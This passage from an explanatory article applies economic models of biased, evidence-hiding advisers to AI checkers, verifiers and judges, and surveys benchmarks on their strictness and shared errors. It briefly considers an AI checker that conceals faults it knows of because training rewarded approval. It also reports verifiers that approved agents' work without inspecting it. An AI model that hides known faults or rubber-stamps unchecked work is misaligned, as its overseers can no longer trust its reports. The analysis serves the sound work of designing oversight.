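If the advisers spoke in the opposite order, the same construction would hide the bottom of the scale instead of the top. This suggests why a further turn might help. The published version of the article, *A model of expertise* (2001), shows that full revelation is possible when the advisers have opposite biases and the debate includes a rebuttal. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) similarly finds that, among the simplest ways of consulting advisers, only hearing two opposed advisers publicly and in sequence is both efficient and robust to collusion between them. In that arrangement, the first adviser's report determines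 how much proof the second has to supply.

### Why two extremists reveal nothing

Krishna and Morgan call a lenient adviser an *extremist* if that adviser prefers the top score to the deserved one, however bad the work is. On the 100-point scale, this means a bias of at least 50 points. A strict extremist always prefers the bottom score to the deserved one.

The arrangement in the last table works only if the lenient adviser has a reason to agree with an honest score. The alternative must therefore be a score so high that even the lenient adviser wouldn't prefer it. For a lenient extremist, that score would be at least 100 points above the truth, which is off the scale. The extremist objects to honest and dishonest scores alike, so the decision maker learns nothing from the objection. A strict extremist then has no reason to be honest, because the decision maker couldn't use an objection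 to detect a dishonest score.

Krishna and Morgan call this the "crossfire effect", after the American television show *Crossfire*, which regularly paired an avowed right-wing extremist with an avowed left-wing one. A single extremist can still be useful, but only as the first speaker. If a strict adviser with a bias of 50 points speaks before a lenient one with a bias of 33, the decision maker learns any quality below 33 exactly. If the two biases are swapped and the strict adviser still speaks first, the decision maker learns nothing.

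An AI system instructed to argue for acceptance regardless of the work's quality behaves as an extremist in this sense. Pairing it with a system instructed to argue for rejection can help a judge only if the two point to evidence the judge can check, and cheap-talk models leave out such evidence.

### Advocates with evidence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts study advisers who can hide evidence but can't fake it. For example, a programmer's advocate might show a judge a test that the code passes and hide one that it fails. A sufficiently sceptical judge can handle this without a rival advocate by assuming that any missing test result is bad. The advocate then has a reason to show every result that isn't the worst possible.

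But this scepticism works only if the judge knows which tests the advocate could have run and which way the advocate leans. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between advocates doesn't generally make up for a lack of that knowledge. If the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even remove the need for it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the underlying condition: the judge learns the full truth if, whatever it is, at least one advocate wants it known. Opposed advocates are therefore most attractive when the judge knows much less than they do, as a person reviewing the work of a very capable AI system might.

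Advisers may have to look for evidence before they can present it. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, model rivals who choose which investigations to commission when one side's gain is always the other's loss. They show that the truth typically comes out in every equilibrium, because each side can guarantee itself at least the payoff from full revelation by commissioning an investigation that reveals everything. The result fails when the rivals can choose from only a very limited set of investigations, and competition can then reduce what the decision maker learns. Two AI advocates that can only read the same summary of a file may be in that position.

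Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why an organisation might pay two advocates for opposing sides instead of one neutral investigator. Suppose a company is deciding whether to expand a product, drop it or leave it alone. Strong evidence for both expanding and dropping it would cancel out, so the company would leave the product alone, as it would if nobody had found anything. If the company pays a single investigator according to the decision, a fee for "leave it alone" also rewards doing no work. If the fee is for recommending a change, an investigator who has found evidence for one side has a reason to stop looking or to hide evidence for the other. Two advocates, each paid when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search.

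A company could also pay for the evidence itself. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to such contracts and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. AI systems don't need fees, but training rewards could create the same problem. If developers reward a single reviewer only for the final decision, it might learn to stop after finding evidence on one side.

### When a rival makes an adviser disclose less

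Disclosing evidence takes effort, so adding an opposing adviser can make matters worse. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advisers who may or may not have evidence and who care only about what the decision maker believes in the end. In its model, when disclosure takes no effort, adding another adviser doesn't change what the first one discloses.

Suppose an adviser's evidence would convince the decision maker that a project has a 60 per cent chance of success, while silence would leave the estimate at 50 per cent. Disclosure is burdensome enough that the adviser will do it only for a gain of at least 10 percentage points. If a second adviser joins, the first, who believes that 60 per cent is right, expects the newcomer's evidence to move the decision maker towards that figure, perhaps to 55 per cent on average, even if the first stays silent. Disclosure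 would then gain only 5 points, so the first adviser stays silent, whichever way the newcomer is biased. Kartik and colleagues show that the decision maker can end up worse off despite any useful evidence the newcomer brings, even if the two advisers want opposite things.

If advisers face fines or damage to their reputation for hiding evidence, the effect reverses. Each adviser then discloses more when another adviser is present, and the decision maker always benefits. A developer who can read an AI adviser's logs could, in principle, create this situation by penalising the adviser for withholding evidence during training.

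Gathering evidence can also take money and effort. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) found that advisers invest less in information when others invest more. A decision maker may therefore prefer to consult a single biased adviser, even when a second with the opposite bias is available.

Emons and Fluet (2019), in *Strategic communication with reporting costs*, show that silencing one side can help when both sides know the truth and pay to prove it. Suppose a judge must estimate a score between 0 and 100. Scores near 50 are the most common, and scores become steadily rarer towards 0 and 100. Proving the true score costs either side the equivalent of 10 points. With no report, the judge settles on 50. Neither side then reports a true score between 40 and 60, which covers 36 per cent of cases, because doing so would move the judge by less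 than 10 points.

If the judge hears only the side that wants low scores, that side has to prove any low score. The judge takes silence to mean that the true score is about 80, and the side reports every score below 70. It stays silent over a longer range, from 70 to 100, but that range covers only 18 per cent of cases, and the typical error falls from 3.4 points to 3.0. The gain depends on middling scores being common. With other distributions or costs, the judge may do better by hearing both sides.

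### Slanting on purpose and making mistakes

Krishna and Morgan's results depend on their assumption that the advisers know the truth exactly. In a variant where both advisers report at the same time, even two lenient advisers can reveal everything, because the decision maker adopts the lower of their scores and neither gains by exaggerating. But if each adviser sees the truth with even a tiny random error, full revelation is no longer an equilibrium.

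The advantage of opposite biases may also shrink when advisers have different, imperfect information. In the survey *Learning from Experts*, Valsecchi (2018) describes a 1993 model by David Austen-Smith in which two advisers receive separate, imperfect signals about which of two states is true. The decision-maker learns more by hearing them in sequence than together, but it makes little difference whether their biases are alike or opposed. Each adviser can contribute something new whichever way they lean, whereas Krishna and Morgan's advisers have identical information, so a second one can help only by changing what the first one reports.

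Valsecchi separates models of strategic experts, who may gain by misleading, from models that treat experts as honest but fallible sources of data. An AI checker can resemble either. In the banking example, a lenient checker might pass the typed-in valuation because it never noticed that the formula was missing. An opponent's incentives can't make it disclose a fault it hasn't found. The opponent can help by finding the fault itself, which requires different evidence or different blind spots but doesn't require opposite preferences.

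Krishna and Morgan point out that if the first of their advisers were honest, the second would have no value. For honest checkers that make mistakes, the value of pairing depends on how their errors overlap. The economic argument applies better to an AI system that knows of a fault but has learned not to report it, perhaps because training rewarded approval. Developers would need to know whether their checker is missing faults or concealing them, and a high rate of false accepts could result from either.

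### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the position of Crawford and Sobel's adviser. Each model saw the true state, a number between 0 and 1, and a payoff rule that favoured an action 0, 1, 4, 8 or 12 points above the truth on a 100-point scale. It then sent a message to a receiver. The researchers collected 39,569 responses and excluded Llama 3.3 70B from the pooled results because it often broke the required format.

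The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 1 point, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.2 points of that sum. In equilibrium, the models would instead have named one of seven ranges at the smallest positive bias and one of two at the largest. At the largest bias, the messages carried 82 per cent of the available information by the researchers' measure, compared with 18 per cent in the most informative equilibrium. It made almost no difference whether the instructions emphasised honesty or the model's own payoff.

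If the true score is 40, a model with an upward bias of 12 reports 52. The benchmark didn't test downward biases, but a model with an equal downward bias would report 28, and the two reports would average 40. Anyone who knows the bias can also get 40 without a second model by subtracting 12 from the first report. That report already contains all the information the first model has about the score, so pairing it with an opposing model wouldn't reveal any more.

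If the size of a model's bias is unknown, a partner's report cancels it only when the two opposite biases happen to be equal in size. Someone who knows that the work deserves an average score of 50 could do better by collecting many reports from one model. If those reports average 62, the model's bias is 12 points.

Correcting for an adviser's bias is harder when the decision maker doesn't know its direction. Mezzetti (2020) shows that some experts can then get exactly the outcome they want, even when evidence is verifiable. Assigning two models opposite biases would at least make the directions known, provided the models follow the assignment and have no stronger bias of their own.

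The models' openness may also depend on the set-up. The receiver in the benchmark was a statistical procedure that the researchers had fitted to each model's messages using the true states. It removed the exaggeration, so a vaguer message would only have lowered the model's payoff. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of messages. The other four almost never did. At least some models can therefore give strategically vague advice when prompted, but the experiment does not show whether they would do so unprompted if it raised their payoff.

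## Do AI systems err in opposite directions?

Some AI systems are much stricter than others on the same material, so partners with opposite tendencies exist. But a model that is strict on one task may be lenient on another, and a new version can differ sharply from the old one. Several of the measured differences also look like differences in threshold, which a single checker could reproduce by changing its own threshold.

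### Probabilities that don't add up

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested whether language models favour good outcomes when they estimate probabilities. They wrote 60 short scenarios about such matters as exams, product launches and exercise routines, without any statistics from which to calculate an answer. For each scenario they asked a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. The *skew* measures how far they miss:

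skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 per cent chance of passing an exam and, when asked the reverse, a 20 per cent chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80 per cent chance of passing, so the skew is 72 − 80, or −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They average the skew over the scenarios and over five to ten runs, leaving out answers of exactly 50.

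By this measure, 14 of the 16 models tested were optimistic, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it correctly and the skew disappeared.

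GPT-5.4 averages +10.0 and Sonnet 4.6 averages −7.7, so the two seem well suited to pairing. Averaging both models' answers to both questions largely cancels the skews, leaving (10.0 − 7.7) ÷ 2, or about +1.2.

However, the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are misleading, because a positive skew means that a model tends to give a high probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. The formula is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a high estimate of failure also counts as optimism. A model that always gives success 80 per cent and failure 20 per cent may be far too hopeful, but its skew is zero. GPT-5.4's answers about the exam look hopeful, yet they count as pessimistic because they add up to only 92.

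The next table uses the average answers that Cho and Koshiyama report for six models from a smaller set of runs. The last column is the average of each model's P(success) and 100 − P(failure).

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | P(success), both answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
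| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4 gives higher probabilities than Sonnet 4.6 to both success and failure, so it would seem the more pessimistic of the two if they were asked only about failure. The models are almost 11 points apart on success, but only about 2 points apart when each model's two answers are combined. On the combined measure, Sonnet 4.6 is slightly more optimistic than Gemini Pro 3.1, which is an optimist according to the skew.

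Asking one model both questions and combining the answers therefore removes its skew by construction, without a second model. The combined estimate may still be inaccurate, because skew measures inconsistency, not distance from the truth. A model with no skew could be off by 30 points every time, and the scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to check its estimates against.

### How post-training shifts the lean

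To find out where the skew comes from, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models, which have only learned to continue raw text, with the chat versions companies made from them. The chat versions have also had *post-training*, the later training that shapes a model's manner, caution and helpfulness.

Post-training lowered the skew of all five of Alibaba's Qwen models by 5.6 to 16.2 points and raised the skew of all four of Meta's Llama models by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Qwen3-14B, for instance, went from +16.1 to −0.1, while Llama-3.1-70B went from −3.1 to +12.2. The largest change was in Google's small Gemma-2-2b, from −17.5 to +36.0. The skew of the remaining model, Mistral-Small-24B, fell by 2.8 points, but only about a tenth of the base version's answers were usable.

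Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training determines the sign of the bias. Their figures support a weaker claim, that post-training shifts the bias in different directions in different model families. Qwen2.5-7B's bias was still positive after its shift, at +9.0, and Qwen3-1.7B's was already negative before post-training took it from −12.4 to −21.4. The chat version of Qwen3-1.7B has a far more negative skew than either of the Claude models, so negative skews are not unique to Anthropic's models.

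Nobody has yet shown which part of post-training is responsible. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's training rewarded truthfulness while Llama's rewarded helpfulness, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a developer could train two copies of one model to err in opposite directions, though the copies could still miss the same errors.

### Strict and lenient judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared how strictly 12 models mark essays, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data. Each model marked the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli compared the results with marks that human assessors had given on public essay-correction websites.

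On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked essays 30 points higher than the human assessors did. The other eleven models marked lower than the assessors, by 189 points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 23 to 148 points for the rest. Despite these differences, all twelve models were about equally good at telling better essays from worse ones, with correlations between their marks and the human marks of 0.47 to 0.56.

Llama 3.3 70B and Sonnet 4.6 err in opposite directions, but they make a poor pair because averaging their marks gives a result about 80 points too low, a larger bias than Llama's alone. Llama would balance better with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which was 23 points too harsh, but neither has much bias to cancel. Llama was the only lenient judge in the panel, so any pair with opposite biases has to include it.

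Even a pair whose average biases cancelled exactly would remove only part of the error. Sunkavalli subtracted each judge's average bias, estimated from 100 essays with human marks. The typical error across the judges fell from 191 points to 160, so most of it did not come from a constant bias. Estimating the bias from only ten essays reduced the error to 167.

A judge can also be lenient with weak essays and strict with strong ones. On average, the models marked the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Errors in the human marks exaggerate this pattern, because the essays with the highest marks include some that the assessors overrated. Sunkavalli therefore also checked four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained people, using one person's marks to sort the essays and the other's to judge the models. The pattern held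 in two sets, was absent in one and reversed in the last. Where it holds, averaging a strict judge with a lenient one could correct the overall level of the marks and still favour weak writers over strong ones.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) found a similar spread among judges of factual answers. The researchers asked AI systems questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts had broken the correct answers into separate claims, and three models judged whether each response contained each claim. On the same responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7 per cent of the claims, GPT-5.4 53.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 63.5 per cent.

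These judges behave almost exactly like checkers that differ only in threshold. Gemini and Opus gave different verdicts on 22.1 per cent of the claims, and their pass rates differ by 21.8 percentage points. Opus must therefore have passed, and Gemini failed, nearly every claim they disagreed on, with the reverse happening on only about 0.2 per cent of claims. Accepting a claim only when both judges pass it would give almost exactly Gemini's verdicts, and accepting it when either does would give almost exactly Opus's. The pass rates don't show which judge is more accurate.

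### Checkers of agents' work

Essay markers may be mostly strict, but checkers of agents' work are often lenient. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) split software and data tasks among three AI agents. A planner read the full requirements, an executor did the work and a verifier decided whether the result met the requirements. The verifier could read the files and the executor's test logs but couldn't run anything. Fixed automatic tests then showed whether the work was good. The table covers the 1,083 runs in which the verifier gave a valid verdict.

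| Verifier | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

All three verifiers were lenient, so none could serve as a strict partner for the others. Gemini 3 Flash also had trouble telling good work from bad. It accepted more bad work and rejected more good work than GPT-5.4 Mini, which a difference in threshold cannot explain. In the bell-curve model, its discrimination (d′) was about 0.15, compared with about 2.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

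Kim and colleagues read the false accepts and found that Haiku often approved work without inspecting the evidence, while Gemini often repeated the executor's claim to have finished. This is credulity as Chen and colleagues use the term, and a higher threshold would not fix it.

The 49.4 per cent figure depends on which runs are counted. In another 942 runs, the verifier produced no valid verdict, for reasons such as timeouts or software failures. Counting those as rejections lowers the false-accept rate to 22.3 per cent. The rate was 38.7 per cent on a subset of tasks whose automatic tests the researchers had audited. The verifiers were small, inexpensive models that could not run tests, so the results may not apply to stronger models with better tools. However, Jain and colleagues found a strong tendency to approve among 14 other AI judges.

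Dücker and colleagues' study of investment-banking tasks shows that the direction in which a checker tends to err also depends on the software around the model. They built a checker called Gandalf, which opens the agent's finished files and chooses what to inspect. They compared it with three others, including AutoRubric and Archipelago, and repeated the comparison on personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and making bookings. All four checkers in the next table ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash.

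| Checker on personal-assistant tasks | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 6% | 4% |
| AutoRubric | 10% | 4% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 21% | 19% |
| Archipelago | 3% | 50% |

Archipelago was extremely strict on these tasks, although TeamBench's verifier based on the same model accepted 77 per cent of bad work. Dücker and colleagues suggest that the extracted text Archipelago relies on is poor evidence of what an agent's tools did, such as whether a message was sent. Without that evidence, a checker may conclude that the agent never did the work. Loosening the threshold of a checker that is strict for this reason would make it accept work it still can't verify.

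Replacing the model behind a checker can make it stricter or more lenient without much change in overall performance. On the banking tasks, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash accepted 14 per cent of unmet criteria and rejected 7 per cent of met ones. With OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1-Sol, it accepted only 3 per cent of unmet criteria but rejected 16 per cent of met ones. Dücker and colleagues found no clear difference between the two versions in F1, a score that combines how many unmet criteria a checker finds with how often its objections are right. Written guidance on banking conventions had a smaller effect, making Gandalf mark criteria unmet about 2 percentage points more often.

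### Checkers of citations

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated checkers on the same AI-written summaries of scientific literature. Each checker judged whether the cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent across the checkers.

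Goo and colleagues also tested the checkers on 208 claims and passages that people had already labelled. The results show how much of the range comes from strictness.

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 3% | 75% |

AttrScore-3B is lenient and the other four are strict. The strictest, DeBERTa-NLI, rejects three-quarters of properly supported claims, so false alarms probably make up much of the 18 per cent.

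Three of the checkers also gave scores, so their ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones can be compared separately from their thresholds. When Goo and colleagues compared the two kinds of claim, AttrScore-3B scored the supported claim higher 88 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 87 per cent and DeBERTa-NLI 90 per cent. With 208 examples, these differences are too small to show which checker is better. The lenient AttrScore-3B and the strict DeBERTa-NLI are therefore about equally good at this, and adjusting the threshold of either could produce a checker of intermediate strictness.

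The same three checkers often disagreed about which citations to flag. On 300 cited sentences, one checker accepted 60 to 80 per cent of the citations that another flagged. Different blind spots could explain this, but so could different thresholds. Suppose two checkers rank every citation in the same order, but the strict one flags 15 in 100 and the lenient one flags only 3 of those 15. The lenient checker then accepts 80 per cent of the citations that the strict one flags.

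Verifiers in TeamBench leaned towards acceptance, but most of the essay judges and citation checkers were too strict, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that AI checkers are lenient. A designer who assumes every model is lenient and adds a strict partner to compensate could make an already strict checker worse.

### Willingness to guess

Systems that answer questions can also tend either to guess or to decline when they don't know the answer. A model that guesses more readily doesn't necessarily give more wrong answers, because it may also know more. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, giving 5 wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest gives 6.

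A cautious model can be a useful check on one that guesses, since its refusal to answer is a warning that the guess may be wrong. But if both know the same things, the guessing model could provide the same warning by reporting its confidence.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more wrong answers. Anyone looking for a cautious partner for an OpenAI model would have chosen Claude. Both companies have since released new models, so that choice may no longer be right.

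### How far a lean carries over

A model's skew can be quite stable within one kind of question. Cho and Koshiyama tested models on their scenarios in six languages, and GPT-5.4's skew stayed between +9.0 and +11.5, while Sonnet 4.6's stayed between −7.7 and −9.1. Across 17 models, the skew varied almost five times as much between models as between languages. Making the scenario about "you" or "your friend" made little difference. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its average estimate by only 3.6 points.

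Changing the kind of question had a much larger effect. In a small trial with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. Six of the seven models now had negative skews, and GPT-5.4 went from +10.0 to −37.4. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two recommendations don't have to add up to 100. A model may reasonably give weak recommendations both for approving a plan and for postponing it.

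Comparisons between judges give better evidence that a judge's lean doesn't transfer from one task to another. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient of the three judges in the office benchmark, but it marked the Brazilian essays 147 points too low on average, which made it one of the harshest markers there. Sunkavalli found further changes between the Brazilian essays and the English ones. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge in Portuguese but was in the middle of the panel in English, where Haiku 4.5 was harshest. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, marked the English essays too low by 19 per cent of the scale. All 11 models that marked the English essays were too harsh on all four sets, so no two of them could have cancelled each other's bias.

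The wording of the instructions can also affect which judges are stricter than others. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking guide, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient changed considerably in English (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 means an identical order) but stayed much the same in Portuguese (0.89).

New versions of a model can unbalance a pair even if the task and instructions stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five older models with their successors on the Brazilian essays.

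| Change of version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points lower |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points higher |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points lower |

If a designer had balanced Sonnet 4.5 with an equally lenient judge, the update to Sonnet 4.6 would have lowered the pair's average mark by about 66 points. Marking the same 20 essays with both the old and new versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably would take about 100 essays.

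## How often different AI systems make the same mistake

Two checkers can differ greatly in strictness and still be wrong about the same work. Researchers have measured how much models' mistakes overlap on exam questions, sentence classification, mathematics, forecasts and rough estimates. In each case, models from different companies shared many more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent.

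### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace's Open LLM Leaderboard (349 models and 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

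| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% | 100% |

Some models that make the same mistakes are obviously related, such as two versions of one Llama model. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 picked the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

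In a regression on Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rose to about 74 per cent. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 7 points, a shared base architecture 8, and higher accuracy in both models about 5. Choosing a second checker from a different company therefore reduces the overlap only a little, and choosing the two most accurate models increases it.

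Kim and colleagues found much the same outside exams. They had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, then compared the ratings for 450 of these pairs with ratings by people. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

Shared wrong answers also distort scores when one model grades another. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, this judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80. Both miss the other 20, and if they pick the same wrong answer on 12 of them, the judge gives the weaker model 72 instead of 60. Now suppose a stronger model gets 90 right, including the judge's 80. The judge marks ten of the stronger model's correct answers wrong and, if the two share wrong answers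 at the same rate, marks six of its wrong answers correct, so the stronger model scores 86 instead of 90.

A judge that accepts 12 wrong answers as correct is lenient with weak models and strict with strong ones, for reasons unrelated to its threshold. Pairing it with a stricter judge would not remove the leniency if the stricter judge accepted the same 12 answers.

Agreement on wrong answers is a less useful measure for yes-or-no checkers, because two checkers that are both wrong about a piece of work always give the same verdict. The important measure for them is how often both are wrong about the same piece of work.

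### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven companies made the same mistake. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. By that standard, each model was wrong on between 28 and 36 per cent of the pairs.

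The *error correlation* of two judges is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if each tends to be right where the other is wrong. The average across the 36 possible pairs was 0.391.

A correlation can be converted into an effective number of votes. Suppose each of k judges has an error with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

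(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

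The same formula shows what a pair is worth.

| Error correlation of the pair | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 0.60 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of the 36 pairs) | 1.25 |
| 0.39 (the average pair) | 1.44 |
| 0.16 (the lowest of the 36 pairs) | 1.72 |
| 0 (independent errors) | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.5 |

The last row shows the ideal for a pair with opposite errors, and no pair in the panel came close to it. Good checkers can't reach it at all, because if two judges are each wrong on fewer than one case in six, the correlation between their errors can't fall as low as −0.2, even if they are never wrong together.

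All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51 items, and they gave at least two different wrong answers on the other 22. A rule that escalates disagreements would have sent those 22 to a person but missed the other 29.

The judges also shared a tendency to label items as contradictions when people had not. This accounted for about half of their errors on these 51 items, although only 16.5 per cent of all items were contradictions.

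Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes. On two other sets of sentence pairs and a test of choosing the better of two AI responses, the nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

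Kohli estimates that ten people would provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of sentence pairs, which corresponds to an error correlation between people of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But the comparison with models favours people, because the answer key is their own most common answer. With three possible labels, at least a third of the people count as right on every item, whereas all the models can be wrong.

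A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. The average error correlation was 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points on one set of sentence pairs and lost to it on the other two. Model families mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

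### Questions that defeat every model

Many ways of combining models return an answer that one of the models gave, so they are wrong whenever every model is wrong. These include majority votes, routers, which pick one model for each question, and cascades, which try a cheap model before a more expensive one. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if the all-wrong rate, the share of questions every model gets wrong, is β, none of these methods can be right more than 1 − β of the time.

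Chen gave 67 models from 21 companies mathematics problems that required a written answer. On 17 of 330 problems (5.2 per cent), every model was wrong. A method that picks one model's answer to each problem could therefore score at most 94.8 per cent. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent, so choosing among the models' answers could add at most about 11 percentage points.

The limit does not apply to methods that add something new, such as a critic that finds fresh evidence or a person who reviews every case.

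Engineers often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but for three or more models, this average doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong. Suppose two groups of three models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. In group A, all three models miss the same eight questions, and each model misses another 12 alone. In group B, each pair of models misses a different eight questions together, and each model misses another four alone. Every model misses 20 questions and every pair shares eight of them, so the average correlation is the same in both groups, but all three models are wrong on eight questions in group A and on none in group B.

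| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Questions each pair gets wrong together | 8 | 8 |
| Error correlation of each pair | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Questions all three get wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Questions a majority vote gets wrong | 8 | 24 |

Measurements of single models and pairs are the same for both groups. A method that always picked a right answer when at least one model gave it would be right on 92 questions in group A and all 100 in group B. But majority voting does much worse in group B, because two models are wrong together on 24 questions and outvote the third. A low all-wrong rate means only that at least one model usually has the right answer, and someone still has to identify which answer that is.

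Chen calculated how often all 67 models would fail on the same problem if only pairwise correlations linked their failures. The calculation used a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that banks have used to estimate how many loans will default together. It predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1 per cent from the average correlation and 2.3 per cent from the full set of pairs. The observed rate was 5.2 per cent, more than twice as high, which suggests that some problems cause all the models to fail together. Because all the models failed on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.0 and 8.1 per cent. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five (7.9 per cent).

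For a pair of models, the two error rates and the correlation between them fully determine how often both are wrong. Chen's predictions were accurate for groups of two but became increasingly too low as the groups grew. Someone choosing two checkers can therefore rely on the correlation between them, but a larger panel requires counting the cases on which every member fails.

### Errors in the same direction

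Opposite tendencies help with estimates when one estimate is too high and the other too low, so the direction of shared errors matters as well as their frequency.

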